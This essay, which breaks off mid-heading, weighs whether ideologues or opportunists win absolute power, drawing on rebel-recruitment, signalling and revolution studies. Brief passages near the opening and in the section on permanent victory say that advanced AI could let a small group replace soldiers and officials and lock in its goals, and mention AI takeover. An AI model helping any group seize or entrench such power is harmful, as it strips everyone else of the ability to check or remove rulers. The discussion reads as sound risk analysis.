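# Ideologues and opportunists in the contest for absolute power

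## Ideologues, opportunists and what it means to win absolute power

Contests for supreme power over a state include revolutions, civil wars, coups, and succession struggles inside a ruling party. Some contenders want power in order to carry out a doctrine about how society should be ordered. Others want power itself, or the wealth, safety and status that come with it, and use doctrines as tools. Scholars of politics have long asked which kind is more likely to win, and they have not settled the question.

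A ruler whom nobody can check imposes his goals on everyone else, and those goals can outlast his reasons for adopting them. Fidel Castro won the Cuban revolution in January 1959 and tied his government to communism only afterwards. Leader Maynard argues in *Ideology and armed conflict* that he did so largely because the Cold War rewarded the choice, yet Cuban leaders came to believe the doctrine quite sincerely and built it deep into the country's institutions. Until now, death, quarrels among heirs and foreign enemies have sooner or later ended absolute rule or softened its programme. Advanced AI could weaken all of these checks if a small group could use it to replace soldiers, police and officials, and then keep its goals fixed for as long as it liked.

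### The contenders

An ideologue is a contender whose final goals come from a doctrine he believes, and who will give up some power or safety to serve it. A final goal is something a person wants for its own sake. Islamic State, the jihadist group that ruled parts of Iraq and Syria from 2014, seems to be an example. It refused to cooperate with other groups and imposed its strict reading of Islamic law on conquered towns, often to its own detriment, and many of the scholars Leader Maynard cites attribute this partly to its members' sincere commitment. The inference is reasonable but not certain, since miscalculation can also lead a group to harm itself.

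An opportunist is a contender whose final goal is power or its rewards, and who adopts or drops doctrines depending on whether they serve that goal. Writers on the break-up of Yugoslavia often describe Slobodan Milošević, the Serbian leader of the 1990s, as an opportunist who used nationalist rhetoric to mobilise support, whatever he privately thought of it.

Some ideologues are also fanatics. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, by Althaus and colleagues, defines fanatics as people who are certain of their doctrine, divide humanity into good and evil, and accept any means to their ends. The Khmer Rouge, whose slogan held that their organisation could not make mistakes, meet this definition. Martin Luther King Jr. had radical convictions but was not a fanatic in this sense, because he stayed open to evidence and rejected violence.

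Absolute power is control of one or more states that no domestic body can check or remove. Stalin had it by the end of the Great Purge of the 1930s, when no remaining party committee, court or army command could have dismissed him. A prime minister with a huge majority does not have it, because voters and judges can still check or remove them. Hitler held absolute power inside Germany even though he later lost it to foreign armies, since the definition covers only domestic bodies.

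Ideologues and opportunists are easier to define than to tell apart. They behave differently only when following a doctrine conflicts with gaining power. For most of a struggle there is no such conflict, since a believer needs power to carry out his programme as badly as a cynic needs it for himself. Some doctrines make the distinction even harder to draw, as Nazism did by making Hitler's personal rule an article of faith, so that nothing he did to enlarge that rule could show whether he cared more about doctrine or power.

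### Belief and tactics

Leader Maynard calls the common opposition between "ideological" and "pragmatic" a false dichotomy. Lenin, Mao Zedong and Osama bin Laden all gave enormous attention to strategy, and he argues that this was part of their political worldview, not a sacrifice of principle. He also argues that a doctrine shapes what a person takes his interests to be, so two leaders in the same position may see different threats and opportunities. If he is right, careful calculation is not evidence that a leader was a cynic.

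Two scales help to describe contenders for absolute power. The first concerns ends and runs from sincere to insincere, according to whether the contender wants what his doctrine holds up as good. The second concerns means and runs from flexible to rigid, according to whether he will strike bargains and change allies, tactics and slogans when that would help him. A contender can fall anywhere on either scale.

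| | Flexible about means | Rigid about means |
|---|---|---|
| Believes the doctrine | Lenin, who in 1921 let private trade return in order to save a communist state | Gandhi, who sought the end of British rule and held to non-violence |
| Does not believe it | Milošević, on the common reading of him | Officials of the late Soviet Union, who kept up a creed that few of them still held |

A person without convictions, as in the bottom right cell, may still be unable to change course because other people won't let him. Leader Maynard writes that very few people appear to have believed the official ideology by the last decade of the Soviet Union, but that it went on shaping mass behaviour for years because everyone expected everyone else to comply. A cynic can also limit his own options by recruiting believers. According to a review published by H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum for scholars of international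 history and security, promises from the leaders of extremist rebel groups may look credible because other extremists in the group would punish a leader who broke them.

Fanatics are flexible about means in that they will use any violence, but they tend to reject compromise as betrayal. A contender can make a retreat like Lenin's over private trade only if he can tell a concession from a surrender.

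A contender's words are weak evidence of whether he is sincere. During the Cold War, Hmong fighters in Laos asked the United States for help as anti-communists, while Hmong across the border in Thailand, fighting a US-backed government, sided with the Thai Communist Party. Leader Maynard takes this example from earlier work that treats both alignments as purely tactical. In *The Extremist's Advantage in Civil Wars* (2017), the political scientist Barbara Walter separates "political entrepreneurs", whose goal is to win the war and gain power, from "ideologues", whose goal is to establish their perfect vision of society. She argues that entrepreneurs sometimes have strong reasons to preach an extreme doctrine they do not believe, though they need at least some true believers for the strategy to work.

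### Distance from the existing order

"Radical" and "moderate" describe how far a group's stated goals lie from the existing order, which neither of these scales measures. *Extremism and Terrorism* (2024), by the political scientists Joyce and Fortna, gives the most careful version of the idea. It defines a group as more extreme the further its declared aims would move politics from the status quo, counting both how far the group wants to move things on one issue (scale) and how many issues it wants to move (scope). Rebels who would replace capitalism with communism, or a secular state with religious law, are extreme. So were the Contras of Nicaragua, who wanted to go from socialism back to capitalism, and the African National Congress, which wanted to end apartheid. The label carries no blame, and Joyce and Fortna say outright that they favour ending apartheid. The Cobras, a militia in the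 Congo that fought to oust a leader and had no wider programme, count as moderates.

A militia that wants only power is about as opportunist as a contender can be, yet it counts as moderate under this definition. Readers who take "moderate" to mean a principled centrist will misread much of the evidence on who wins civil wars.

Joyce and Fortna define extremism by a group's stated goals, because if groups were called extreme for doing extreme things, the claim that extremists use extreme tactics would be true by definition. They also distinguish extremism from commitment, meaning the readiness to go on bearing costs. A group that wants a small change may refuse to settle for less, while one that wants a revolution may accept a few ministries. They then ask whether groups with radical goals are more likely to carry out deliberately indiscriminate attacks on civilians. Their data on terrorism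 cover 409 rebel groups in 166 conflicts between 1970 and 2013. Among groups fighting for control of the central government, those that wanted to change the state's ideology were nearly 22% more likely to use such attacks. Among groups fighting over territory, secessionists were no more likely to do so than groups that asked only for autonomy. Joyce and Fortna call their conclusions tentative.

Walter measures extremism against the majority opinion of the affected population rather than against the status quo. The Salafi jihadists she studies, who want a caliphate established by force, are extreme by both measures. The African National Congress was extreme only when measured against the status quo, because its goal was close to what most South Africans wanted. Joyce and Fortna object that majority opinion is a poor measure in polarised societies or where the existing order favours a minority,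 and that there is hardly any reliable polling in countries at war. They admit that their own measure also has a weakness. Rebels may overstate their aims as a bargaining position or understate them to look reasonable, and neither researchers nor opponents can know the true aims with perfect accuracy. A count of radical groups therefore reflects the aims that groups professed when the war began, and includes an unknown number of opportunists.

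### Leaders, cadres and followers

A movement can include both ideologues and opportunists. Walter describes the first leaders of Islamic State as a mix of religious zealots, disgruntled tribesmen and former members of Saddam Hussein's secular Baathist regime, who then recruited foot soldiers who knew little about Salafi teaching. In the Yugoslav wars, by contrast, Milošević may have been an opportunist, but Leader Maynard describes the Bosnian Serb leaders whose support he sought, Radovan Karadžić and Ratko Mladić, as key nationalists with whom his claims resonated.

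Leader Maynard distinguishes four ways a doctrine can influence people. Some are committed to the ideas themselves. Others sincerely adopt them because the ideas are tied to a friend, a grievance or an identity they already care about. Some conform because everyone around them does, and the rest use the doctrine as a means to other ends. These distinctions explain how a doctrine can steer a movement in which few people hold it deeply. *Practical Ideology in Militant Organizations* (2020) starts from a similar observation, that commitment among militants is uneven and often ambivalent.

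The mix of ideologues and opportunists matters to whoever leads them. *True Believers, Deserters, and Traitors*, which draws on a survey of former combatants in Colombia, found that fighters who had joined for ideological reasons were less likely to defect overall, but more likely to change sides or go home when their group strayed from its ideology. Fighters who had joined for money were less likely to leave when they had chances to loot. A commander who departed from the group's ideology could therefore lose his ideological fighters while keeping the others.

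Whether ideologues or opportunists win absolute power is a question about the person or small group at the top. Evidence about followers is indirectly relevant, because it helps show what they will tolerate in a leader.

### Two probabilities

The chance that a given ideologue wins can be very different from the chance that the winner is an ideologue, because the second also depends on how many contenders of each kind there are.

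Ideologues can be more likely to win than opportunists and still be a minority of the winners. Suppose that 100 contenders take part in separate struggles. Ten are ideologues, each with a 20% chance of winning, and 90 are opportunists, each with a 5% chance. The expected number of winners is 10 × 0.20 = 2 ideologues and 90 × 0.05 = 4.5 opportunists. Ideologues therefore make up 2 of the 6.5 expected winners, or about 31%, although each is four times as likely to win as an opportunist.

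If ideologues are a share *s* of the contenders and each is *r* times as likely to win as an opportunist, their share of the winners is *sr* / (*sr* + 1 − *s*). If one contender in ten is an ideologue, ideologues would have to be nine times as likely to win as opportunists to make up half of the winners. Ideologues can also be most of the winners while being less likely to win. If 80 of 100 contenders were ideologues with a 5% chance each, and 20 were opportunists with a 10% chance each, ideologues would make up two thirds of the winners. A historian who finds that believers led most successful revolutions would therefore also need to know who lost before concluding that belief helps.

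Opportunists who pretend to be ideologues add another complication. Suppose that, in the first set of invented numbers, ten of the ninety opportunists profess the ideologues' doctrine so well that they too win 20% of the time. The expected winners are now 2 ideologues, 2 pretenders and 4 ordinary opportunists. Groups with a radical programme account for half of the victories, and ideologues for a quarter. Someone who sorted contenders by their manifestos might easily report that ideologues won half.

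People can also change from one type to the other. According to Leader Maynard, Castro adopted communism because it was useful and later came to believe in it, so the share of ideologues among established rulers may differ from the share among people who have just won power.

Someone facing a particular fanatic with an army needs the first probability, while someone who wonders what the next absolute ruler will want, without knowing who the contenders are, needs the second.

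### When a victory could be permanent

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in capability large enough for its holder to overpower all rivals combined. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that whether a technology provides one depends on circumstances, so a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. The entry adds that domination may be a much higher bar than destruction, since the holder may also have to withstand later attacks. Foreign powers could not bring down a ruler with such an advantage the way they brought down Hitler.

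Lock-in is a state in which one set of goals or rulers becomes very hard to ever replace. *what is lock in* collects several definitions. One requires only that some property of the world will very probably hold for a very long time. A narrower one, by the physicist Jess Riedel, supposes a single AI-based authority, with unchanging values, over the whole world. The philosopher William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, expects the variance in the value of the future, roughly the spread between how well and how badly things could still turn out, to shrink by about a third this century. He attributes most of that to causes other than human extinction or a takeover by AI. The figure is his own judgement, and he writes that he is not confident the events behind it will occur.

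A goal is revisable if its holder, or a successor, could still change it in response to argument, evidence or experience. Most rulers' goals have been revisable at least in the sense that the ruler died and someone else took over. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* describes how goals might stop being revisable. People may become able to choose their own beliefs and preferences precisely, and a religious zealot could then give himself unshakeable certainty in his faith. The definition applies to final goals, so a ruler who swaps one official doctrine for another but wants to go on ruling as before has not revised his goals in this sense.

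## Theories of why conviction or cynicism should win

In theory, an opportunist should beat an ideologue, because he can do anything the ideologue can, including preach the same doctrine, and can also strike bargains that the doctrine forbids. Anyone who thinks conviction helps has to explain what a believer can get that a good actor cannot. The usual explanation is that recruits, followers and allies treat a contender differently when they think he is sincere.

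### Building a rebel army

Walter develops this explanation to account for why groups such as Islamic State and Jabhat al-Nusra, then al-Qaeda's branch in Syria, attracted more recruits and money than moderate rebels, even though most Muslims reject their aims. She adds moderate citizens to her entrepreneurs and ideologues. These citizens want to survive, to end up on the winning side, and to live under a government close to their own preferences. They are the majority, so an entrepreneur cannot win without some of them. Walter argues that he can attract them even with a doctrine they dislike, because the doctrine helps him solve three practical problems.

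The leader must first get people to fight. Victory benefits those who stayed at home as much as those who risked their lives, so most people would rather leave the fighting to others. Rebels usually overcome this with pay or loot, or by threatening people who stay out. One former member of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, said he joined once it began killing indiscriminately, because membership would protect him and his business. Pay and threats use up money and men. A leader with a religious doctrine can instead promise fighters paradise and excommunicate deserters, which uses up neither. Excommunication also applies wherever a deserter goes.

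He must also find out which volunteers he can trust, a problem that Walter thinks strict doctrine solves by putting off the half-hearted.

Finally, a rebel leader must convince the public that he will not turn corrupt after the war. Where no court or parliament restrains rulers, any leader can promise honest government and then steal. Walter thinks extremists' promises are more believable because believers in the ranks may punish a leader who breaks them, because a doctrine that regulates most of daily life makes its holders' conduct easier to predict, and because radical Islam has its own laws and jurists who can censure a ruler. A moderate citizen may therefore prefer extremists who carry out some reforms to moderates who carry out none.

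Zealots join early and fight hard. Their victories give the group a reputation that attracts people who care little for its doctrine. Islamic State seems to have understood that it had two audiences. According to the historian William McCants, whom Walter cites, it often relaxed its rules when local support fell, because strictness impressed puritans but put off everyone else.

### Screening recruits

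Screening means demanding so much of recruits that only the committed join or stay. Walter compares several methods. A boot camp uses up the group's own money and instructors. Ordering a recruit to commit an atrocity ties him to the group but turns the local population against it. Strict religious observance is better for the leader because the whole burden falls on the recruit. Salafi jihadists must give up friends and relatives who reject the creed, and Jabhat al-Nusra sent newcomers straight to the front line. Someone who plans to shirk or inform will probably look for a less demanding group.

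The idea comes from the economics of religion. In the early 1990s the economist Laurence Iannaccone asked why churches that demand a lot of their members often thrive. A congregation's worship and mutual help are better when everyone takes part, and half-hearted members take more than they give. Odd dress, dietary rules and bans on outside pleasures drive those members away. Those who remain have fewer other ways to spend their time, so they put more into the church.

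Another economist, Eli Berman, applied this to armed groups, including Hamas and the Taliban. A single member who sells a plan to the enemy can ruin a militia. Members who have given up secular careers and outside friendships have little to turn to if they defect, especially if they also depend on the group for schooling or charity.

But this kind of screening selects for commitment to the group, which doesn't require much belief in its doctrine. A man may accept a strict dress code because his brother is a member, or because the group runs the only working clinic.

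In *Inside Rebellion*, the political scientist Jeremy Weinstein argues that rebel groups with diamonds, drug money or a rich foreign patron can pay recruits instead of screening them, and so attract people who want a quick return. Groups without money must recruit through promises and networks of trust, which appeal only to people willing to wait. Rebels who start out rich therefore tend to have undisciplined troops who prey on civilians. Weinstein contrasts Uganda's National Resistance Army, which started out poor, with Renamo in Mozambique, which Rhodesia and then South Africa supported. The survey of former Colombian combatants is consistent with his argument, since fighters who had joined for money were less likely to leave when they could loot.

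Weinstein's argument explains fighters' behavior better than it explains who wins. Money attracts bad recruits, but it also buys weapons, and a well-armed group of looters can defeat a poor group of believers. A committed army also doesn't show what its commander wants. The National Resistance Army had disciplined recruits when it took the Ugandan capital in 1986 and made its leader, Yoweri Museveni, president. An observer could not have told from their discipline whether he wanted reform or the presidency. Parliament abolished presidential term limits in 2005, and he stayed in office for decades.

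### Leaders who only pretend

In Walter's account, a leader need not believe in his cause, and recruits know that his declarations may be insincere. Ansar al-Islam, a Kurdish group in Iraq, spent years telling the public how it differed from Islamic State and then merged with it in 2014. Walter therefore thinks that leaders need a costly signal, an action that a sincere person would take but a pretender would find too great a sacrifice. Adopting an extreme programme or living austerely, as Osama bin Laden did, can be such a signal.

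A costly signal works only if a pretender would lose more by sending it than he hopes to gain. Suppose that living by a strict creed requires a believer to give up 1 unit of comfort and a cynic 5, because the cynic gets no satisfaction from piety. If leading the movement is worth 3 units, only believers will adopt the creed, and followers can trust anyone who has done so. If it is worth 20 units, cynics will adopt it too, and followers will be unable to tell them from believers by their piety. Absolute power is the largest prize in politics, so followers should find pretenders hardest to detect in contests for it. Walter does not draw this conclusion, but it follows from her argument.

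Believers have an advantage that latecomers will struggle to copy, because they took up the doctrine when followers risked prison for a small and remote prize. A cynic who adopts it on the eve of victory has not taken that risk. Walter makes a related point that armed groups cannot all become Salafi jihadists at will. They need the support of clerics with an established radical reading of Islam, and to get it their leaders must first prove their own devotion, which some refuse to do.

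Believers in the ranks may also keep a pretender from moderating. Al-Qaeda's leaders sometimes tried to limit the movement's extremism and failed because some of its subsidiaries were more extreme.

### Conditions and costs

Walter limits her theory to religious extremists in civil wars. She excludes Hitler's use of Nazism, for example, though she suspects her argument holds wherever groups compete for power amid rapid change and weak enforcement of rules. In civil wars, she expects extremism to give groups an advantage when many of them compete for the same population, when leaders and recruits know little about each other, and when nothing restrains the winner.

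Walter's main evidence is that all three conditions held in the Muslim countries where jihadists did well after 2003. She also finds that Shia factions in Iraq and Syria, which were fewer and had local roots, moved less far towards the extreme than Sunni ones. This fits her theory, but the Sunni groups could also hope for money from wealthy Gulf states, so the comparison does not show that her three conditions caused the difference. Walter accepts that this money and the jihadists' greater brutality may be part of the explanation.

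Extremism does not benefit every group, even when the conditions hold. In 2016, 30% of the major militant groups in Syria and 65% of those in Iraq were not Salafi jihadist. Walter gives several reasons. The fifth jihadist group in a war stands out less than the first did. Extremists also attract American air strikes, tend to splinter, and find it harder to negotiate a settlement. Moderates can get foreign money, which Walter notes may appeal to a leader who wants only to get rich. An opportunist may therefore preach extremism in one war and moderation in another.

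Krcmaric (2018) argues in *Article Review 95* that Walter shows the benefits of extremism without properly weighing the costs. He points out that American drone strikes "decimated" Islamic State and al-Qaeda, especially their leaders, precisely because of their doctrines. He also notes that she never defines the "advantage" in her title, which seems to mean better recruits and more funding. A group can have both and still lose the war, so only a comparison of outcomes across many wars could show whether extremists do better overall.

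Krcmaric also asks whether secular doctrines would work the same way. In Walter's account, an afterlife is the reward that takes a group the fewest resources to offer. Secular doctrines do not promise one, although she suggests that nationalists can promise statues and lasting fame instead. Secular groups can still screen recruits by demanding sacrifices, so they should lose only part of the advantage.

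### Eager vanguards and wary followers

In a popular revolution, a small organised group, or vanguard, needs large numbers of ordinary people to follow it. Shadmehr and Bernhardt, in *Vanguards in Revolution*, model this as a game between a vanguard and a player who represents the citizens. The vanguard decides whether to revolt, and the citizen then decides whether to join. The revolt succeeds only if both take part, and the regime punishes a vanguard that revolts alone. Neither player knows how good life after a revolution would be, but each has some private information about it. In the model, a vanguard is more radical the more it would gain from a successful revolution compared with the citizen.

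The citizen treats the vanguard's decision as evidence. A cautious group that revolts has probably learned something encouraging, but the citizen learns little from the revolt of a group that would act on almost any information. More radical vanguards therefore revolt more often and win fewer followers each time.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows why this can help either side. Suppose a revolution is equally likely to turn out well or badly, and the vanguard has information that is right 80% of the time. A moderate vanguard revolts only when its information is good, which is half the time, and the citizen then puts the chance of a good outcome at 80%. A zealous vanguard always revolts, so the citizen still puts the chance at 50%. If the citizen will join only when at least 70% confident, moderates bring about a revolution half the time and zealots never do. If life is so bad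 that the citizen would join at 40%, zealots always bring about a revolution and moderates still do so only half the time.

The full model has the same two features. When Shadmehr and Bernhardt put numbers into it, the chance of a successful revolution rises with the vanguard's radicalism and then falls. If citizens would do well by abandoning the vanguard, a revolution is most likely to succeed under a vanguard slightly more conservative than they are. But once conditions under the regime fall below a certain level, citizens suddenly prefer a vanguard that will revolt regardless of what it knows. Shadmehr and Bernhardt think this explains why Iranians moved so quickly from the cautious Liberation Movement to Ayatollah Khomeini in the years before 1979, as the Shah became more repressive and the economy deteriorated.

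A regime can exploit citizens' distrust. If it cannot make its opponents very cautious, it may be safer facing extremists than moderates, because extremists struggle to win a following. Shadmehr and Bernhardt use this argument to explain press reports that Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria funded and cooperated with al-Qaeda even while fighting it.

The model does not distinguish ideologues from opportunists, because it defines radicalism by how much the vanguard would gain. A believer who longs for a new society and a cynic who expects to hold power both have a lot to gain, so citizens have the same reason to distrust them. Anyone whose stake in the revolution looks similar to that of ordinary people has the moderate's advantage, whatever he believes.

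### Who starts a revolution

In Egypt in 2011, moderate liberals and conservatives began the protests, and the Muslim Brotherhood joined late. Many models of protest describe this poorly because they let people only obey or rebel, which means that the regime's bitterest opponents always move first. In *The dynamics of revolutions*, Michaeli and Spiro (2025) instead model people who choose how strongly to dissent. Each person has a preferred political position and is uncomfortable expressing any other. The regime punishes people more the further their stated views are from its own, but the punishments weaken as more people speak out. Each person makes the statement that brings the least combined discomfort and punishment.

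Who speaks out first depends on how punishment and the discomfort of hiding one's views increase with distance from the regime's position. Suppose that punishment is twice the distance between what a person says and the regime's position, and that discomfort is the square root of the distance hidden. A moderate opponent whose views are 0.16 away from the regime's would face a punishment of 0.32 for speaking honestly and a discomfort of 0.40 for staying silent, so he speaks. An extremist at a distance of 0.64 would face 1.28 for speaking and 0.80 for silence, so he stays silent. Once enough moderates have spoken out to halve the punishments, the extremist would face only 0.64 for speaking honestly, so he speaks too.

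These costs describe a society where people hate even small departures from their convictions. If people mind only large departures, the extremists will act first. A 2017 draft of the paper puts the Iranian revolution of 1978–79 in this second class. It puts the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989 in a third, in which strong opponents of the regime began with mild demands and became bolder.

The people who start a revolution don't always end up in charge. The Muslim Brotherhood joined the Egyptian protests late and still won the presidency in 2012, but the army removed it a year later. The model stops well before a new ruler emerges, and everyone in it has sincere political views. By the same logic, though, a person without convictions would lose nothing by staying silent, so he would have no reason to speak out while the regime could still punish him. Opportunists should therefore tend to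 join revolutions late, after believers have taken most of the early risks.

### When radicals take over a movement

Chen and Suen (2021), in *Radicalism in Mass Movements*, ask why protest leaders so often make demands that reduce their chances of success. In their model, only the leader knows how bad the country's situation is, so citizens judge it from the size of his demands. Citizens all want some change but disagree about how much, and a movement is more likely to win the more people join it. Nobody joins if the demands are too small, but once they are large enough to attract support, any further increase drives away some of the more moderate supporters.

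If citizens had all the information the leader has, even a radical leader would moderate his programme to keep supporters. But citizens suspect a radical leader of exaggerating how bad things are, because he wants large changes in any case. When things really are bad, he can convince them only by demanding more than an exaggerator would dare to demand. This makes him credible but loses him supporters. If he is radical enough, he is less likely to win when grievances are severe than when they are mild. A moderate leader has no reason to exaggerate, so citizens trust him and he can choose the programme that suits him best.

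Chen and Suen's 2019 draft also allows citizens to decide whether to join the leadership, whose median member sets the demands. The more radical those demands become, the more moderates leave, which makes the median member more radical still. Harsher repression has the same effect because it makes leading more dangerous. Chen and Suen see this pattern at Tiananmen Square. Early demands included fair news coverage of the protests, but by 31 May the student leader Chai Ling was calling for the army to withdraw and for press censorship to end completely. The number of students in the square fell considerably in the last days before the crackdown.

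In this model, radicals become more likely to lead a movement but less likely to win with it. In Walter's theory, extremists also use their doctrine as a signal, but the signal makes them stronger. The theories differ because a few thousand committed fighters can be more useful in a civil war than a large, weakly committed following, so a doctrine that repels most people can still help, whereas a protest movement needs numbers and its chances fall with each supporter it drives away.

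Unlike any leader in Chen and Suen's model, a leader who cared only about winning would always make the smallest demands that could still bring people out, because those would attract the largest crowd. His demands would be the same however bad the situation was, so citizens would learn nothing about it from him. A cynic should therefore do best when grievances are already obvious, as in a famine or after a lost war. A leader with known convictions has more influence when people need someone to tell them how bad things are.

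### Hayek on why the worst get on top

The best-known argument that the unscrupulous have the advantage is "Why the Worst Get on Top", a chapter of *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) by the economist Friedrich Hayek. Hayek was arguing against the view that totalitarian rule had been brutal only because brutal men happened to set it up, and that decent people could run the same system decently.

Friedrich Hayek argued that a would-be dictator needs a large group of people who think alike, and that such a group is unlikely to contain a society's best members. He thought that educated people disagree with one another, so uniform opinions are easier to find among people with lower standards. The dictator can add docile people who have no strong convictions and will accept a ready-made creed. Hayek also thought that people unite more easily around hatred of an enemy than around a constructive plan.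 Once in power, the dictator needs officials who will lie, spy and intimidate. People with scruples refuse such jobs, and those willing to do them get promoted.

Education did not protect people from uniform thinking as reliably as Hayek supposed, since German doctors and university students were among the Nazis' keenest supporters. His argument about promotion is stronger because it depends only on the work being repugnant and people being free to avoid it.

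But Hayek's process filters out people with scruples, and a sincere believer may have none. The fanatics that Althaus and colleagues describe accept any means to their ends, so they would rise in Hayek's system as easily as cynics. Hayek adds that the leader alone decides the goals and that his helpers must have no ideals of their own. This implies that the officials are opportunists but leaves open whether the leader believes in anything. The losers in Hayek's account are sincere people with moral limits, such as the older socialist parties, which he thought were too attached to democracy to use force on the scale required.

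### Freedom to bargain

Flexible leaders can form coalitions that rigid ones cannot. Suppose that four factions hold 30%, 25%, 25% and 20% of the armed strength in a country, and that any alliance with more than half can take power. The leader of the largest faction can win by allying with either of the middle two, so he can get good terms by making them compete. If his doctrine rules out one of them, the other can demand better terms for itself. If it rules out both, he cannot win, because the smallest faction would bring him only to 50%.

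An opportunist can also choose whichever doctrine suits the moment, while an ideologue has to hope that his own will become popular. This advantage seems decisive against a single ideologue, but less so against twenty with different doctrines, since one of them may already have been preaching what the public has just come to want. He will then have a reputation for sincerity that an opportunist cannot quickly acquire, though most of the other nineteen will fail.

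Flexibility can also hurt a leader in bargaining. If he would break any promise for gain, his allies know that he may betray them too, so they will demand guarantees or act against him early. A known believer can at least make credible promises that agree with his doctrine. Walter adds that negotiators sometimes gain from being rigid, because an opponent who needs a settlement must offer more to someone who will reject a mediocre one. This works only if the opponent cannot turn to somebody else. If a rigid faction faces several rivals, they may make a deal without it.

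### Loyal subordinates or able ones

The people best placed to remove a ruler are usually his own subordinates. In "Dictators and Their Viziers" (2011), the economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin argue that an able adviser is dangerous because he can judge which plots against the ruler are likely to succeed.

Suppose a minister earns 10 by staying loyal. Plotters offer him 16 to join them, but he gets nothing if their plot is weak, as half of all plots are. An incompetent minister cannot tell strong plots from weak ones, so betrayal would earn him 8 on average and he stays loyal. A competent minister recognises a strong plot and joins it. The ruler cannot easily solve this by promising larger rewards, because he can pay them only if he survives. Insecure rulers therefore tend to appoint mediocre people they can trust.

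A ruler who fears palace plots may choose loyal ministers over able ones. If new rulers come from the old ruler's inner circle, this favours careerists with no cause of their own. Mediocre ministers may be good enough when the main threat is a plot, but they are a serious handicap in a civil war against a rival with able commanders. The trade-off between loyalty and ability therefore helps opportunists more in succession struggles inside an established regime than in open fighting for power. It also matters less to a ruler who faces no serious plots, since he can safely appoint able people.

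Shared belief can make able ministers less dangerous to a ruler. A minister who believes in the regime's doctrine would lose something by betraying it, and plotters could not easily make up for that loss. An ideologue may therefore be able to employ talented people whom a cynic would have to fear. But a minister who is loyal to the doctrine may turn against a ruler who departs from it, as ideological fighters in Colombia tended to leave groups that strayed from their ideology. A ruler is safest from able believers when the doctrine requires obedience to him personally, as Nazism did.

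## What comparative histories of revolutions show

Each theory of why believers or cynics win also names conditions that would favour the other kind of contender. To find out what happens in practice, historians have compared a few revolutions closely, checking whether events followed the same order and for the same reasons. In the best-known comparison, *The Anatomy of Revolution* (1938), the Harvard historian Crane Brinton examined the English revolution of the 1640s and the American, French and Russian revolutions. He likened their course to a fever that rises to a crisis and then subsides. He hoped to find only rough regularities and refused to predict future revolutions. He used the American revolution as a control because radicals never drove out the moderates there.

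### Brinton's sequence

In the other three cases, a government ran into severe trouble over money or war and then used its troops so clumsily that it fell. Moderates took office, but soon many people were obeying a second set of institutions instead of the government, which historians call dual power. In England these institutions were the New Model Army, which Parliament had raised to fight the king, and the congregations that sympathised with it. In France they were the Jacobin clubs, a national network of political societies, and in Russia the soviets, or councils of workers and soldiers. Extremists gained control of these institutions and used them to remove the moderates in a quick coup. They then ruled by terror until a reaction set in, and one man ended up in charge. Historians call such a reaction Thermidor, after the month in the French revolutionary calendar when the Jacobin leader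 Maximilien Robespierre fell.

Brinton thought that holding office weakened the moderates. The public blamed them for shortages and defeats, while their rivals had few responsibilities. They had promised freedom of speech and assembly, and most of them believed in it, so they hesitated to close radical newspapers or jail radical leaders. They also still treated radicals as allies against the old regime. By the time they changed their minds, most conservatives had emigrated or given up politics, so they had nobody to turn to for support. War weakened the moderates further, because it required central control that they disliked imposing.

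Extremists needed few supporters. Brinton put the Jacobins at no more than 500,000 in a country of over twenty million, and the Bolsheviks, Lenin's radical Marxist party, at under 1% of Russia's population. A small group can decide quickly, and most people eventually tire of politics or become afraid of it. In Moscow's district elections of June 1917, the Socialist Revolutionaries, a party with mostly peasant support, won 375,000 of 647,000 votes. In September the Bolsheviks won 198,000 of 381,000. The Bolsheviks had gained many voters since June, but 198,000 was a majority only because the total vote had fallen by about 40%.

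Brinton first writes that only someone with a touch of fanatical idealism, or able to fake it, could lead at the height of a revolution. He later nearly rules out pretenders, doubting that even the most ambitious hypocrite could use the abstract language of revolution convincingly while running committees and ordering executions. His typical winner is a believer who is flexible about means, such as Lenin, who told colleagues in 1917 that it was senseless to wait for an elected assembly that would not support them. But a skilled pretender would have looked to Brinton just like a believer, so his judgement that the leaders were sincere is weak evidence that pretenders cannot succeed.

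### Chirot on misjudgement

Daniel Chirot, a scholar of Russia and Eurasia, puts more weight on the mistakes of old elites and moderates. In *Revolution as Tragedy*, the opening chapter of his 2020 book, old elites block reforms until their institutions collapse, and moderates with little experience of government inherit the chaos. Chirot calls the moderates' usual error the "La Fayette syndrome", after the Marquis de La Fayette, who tried to reconcile Louis XVI with democracy, lost the trust of both sides, and fled France in 1792. Liberals like him expect people to change their minds in response to evidence, and extreme doctrines seem so unreasonable to them that they recognise the danger too late.

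In *The building blocks of revolution*, a list of conclusions from the same book, Chirot finds this error among other groups too. German conservatives helped Hitler into office in 1933 because they preferred an alliance with him to a compromise with moderate socialists. Many people thought the programmes of Hitler and Lenin were exaggerated to rally supporters.

Chirot's account implies that ideologues can gain from being mistaken for opportunists, because politicians who expect a rival to become reasonable in power have less reason to keep him out of office. Chirot advises readers to assume that extreme words are sincere. His evidence comes from leaders who carried out their programmes, and he does not count those who dropped an extreme programme after winning. His advice also would not have warned Cubans about Castro, who turned to communism after his victory.

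### Girondins and Jacobins, 1793

The Girondins and the Montagnards were rival groups in the National Convention, the assembly that abolished the French monarchy in September 1792. Both wanted a republic, and many members of both had belonged to the Jacobin clubs. The Girondins distrusted the Paris crowds and had more support in the provinces. The Montagnards, who included Robespierre, Georges Danton and the journalist Jean-Paul Marat, were more willing to use emergency powers. They came to dominate the clubs, so "Jacobins" usually refers to them.

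The Girondins were stronger in the assembly and the ministries, but the Montagnards had the Paris Jacobin club and allies in the city government, who could call out the militia. The Girondins tried to use the law against their enemies. In April 1793 they sent Marat for trial, but the court acquitted him. In May a commission they controlled arrested Jacques Hébert, a radical journalist and city official, but protests forced his release within days. Meanwhile the war with Austria, which the Girondins had been most eager to start, was going badly.

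On 2 June 1793 militiamen and a hostile crowd surrounded the Convention and demanded the arrest of 22 Girondins. According to Brinton, the deputies marched out behind their president to assert their authority, found bayonets at every gate, went back inside and voted for the arrests. Lyon, Marseille and Bordeaux resisted the Montagnards that summer, but the Montagnards already held the capital and the machinery of government.

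The Montagnards won mainly because they had armed supporters close to the assembly. Their doctrine helped less than one might expect. They had won over the Paris crowds partly by accepting grain price controls, as an opportunist would have done, though many Montagnards had opposed the controls a few months earlier.

### Kerensky and the Bolsheviks, 1917

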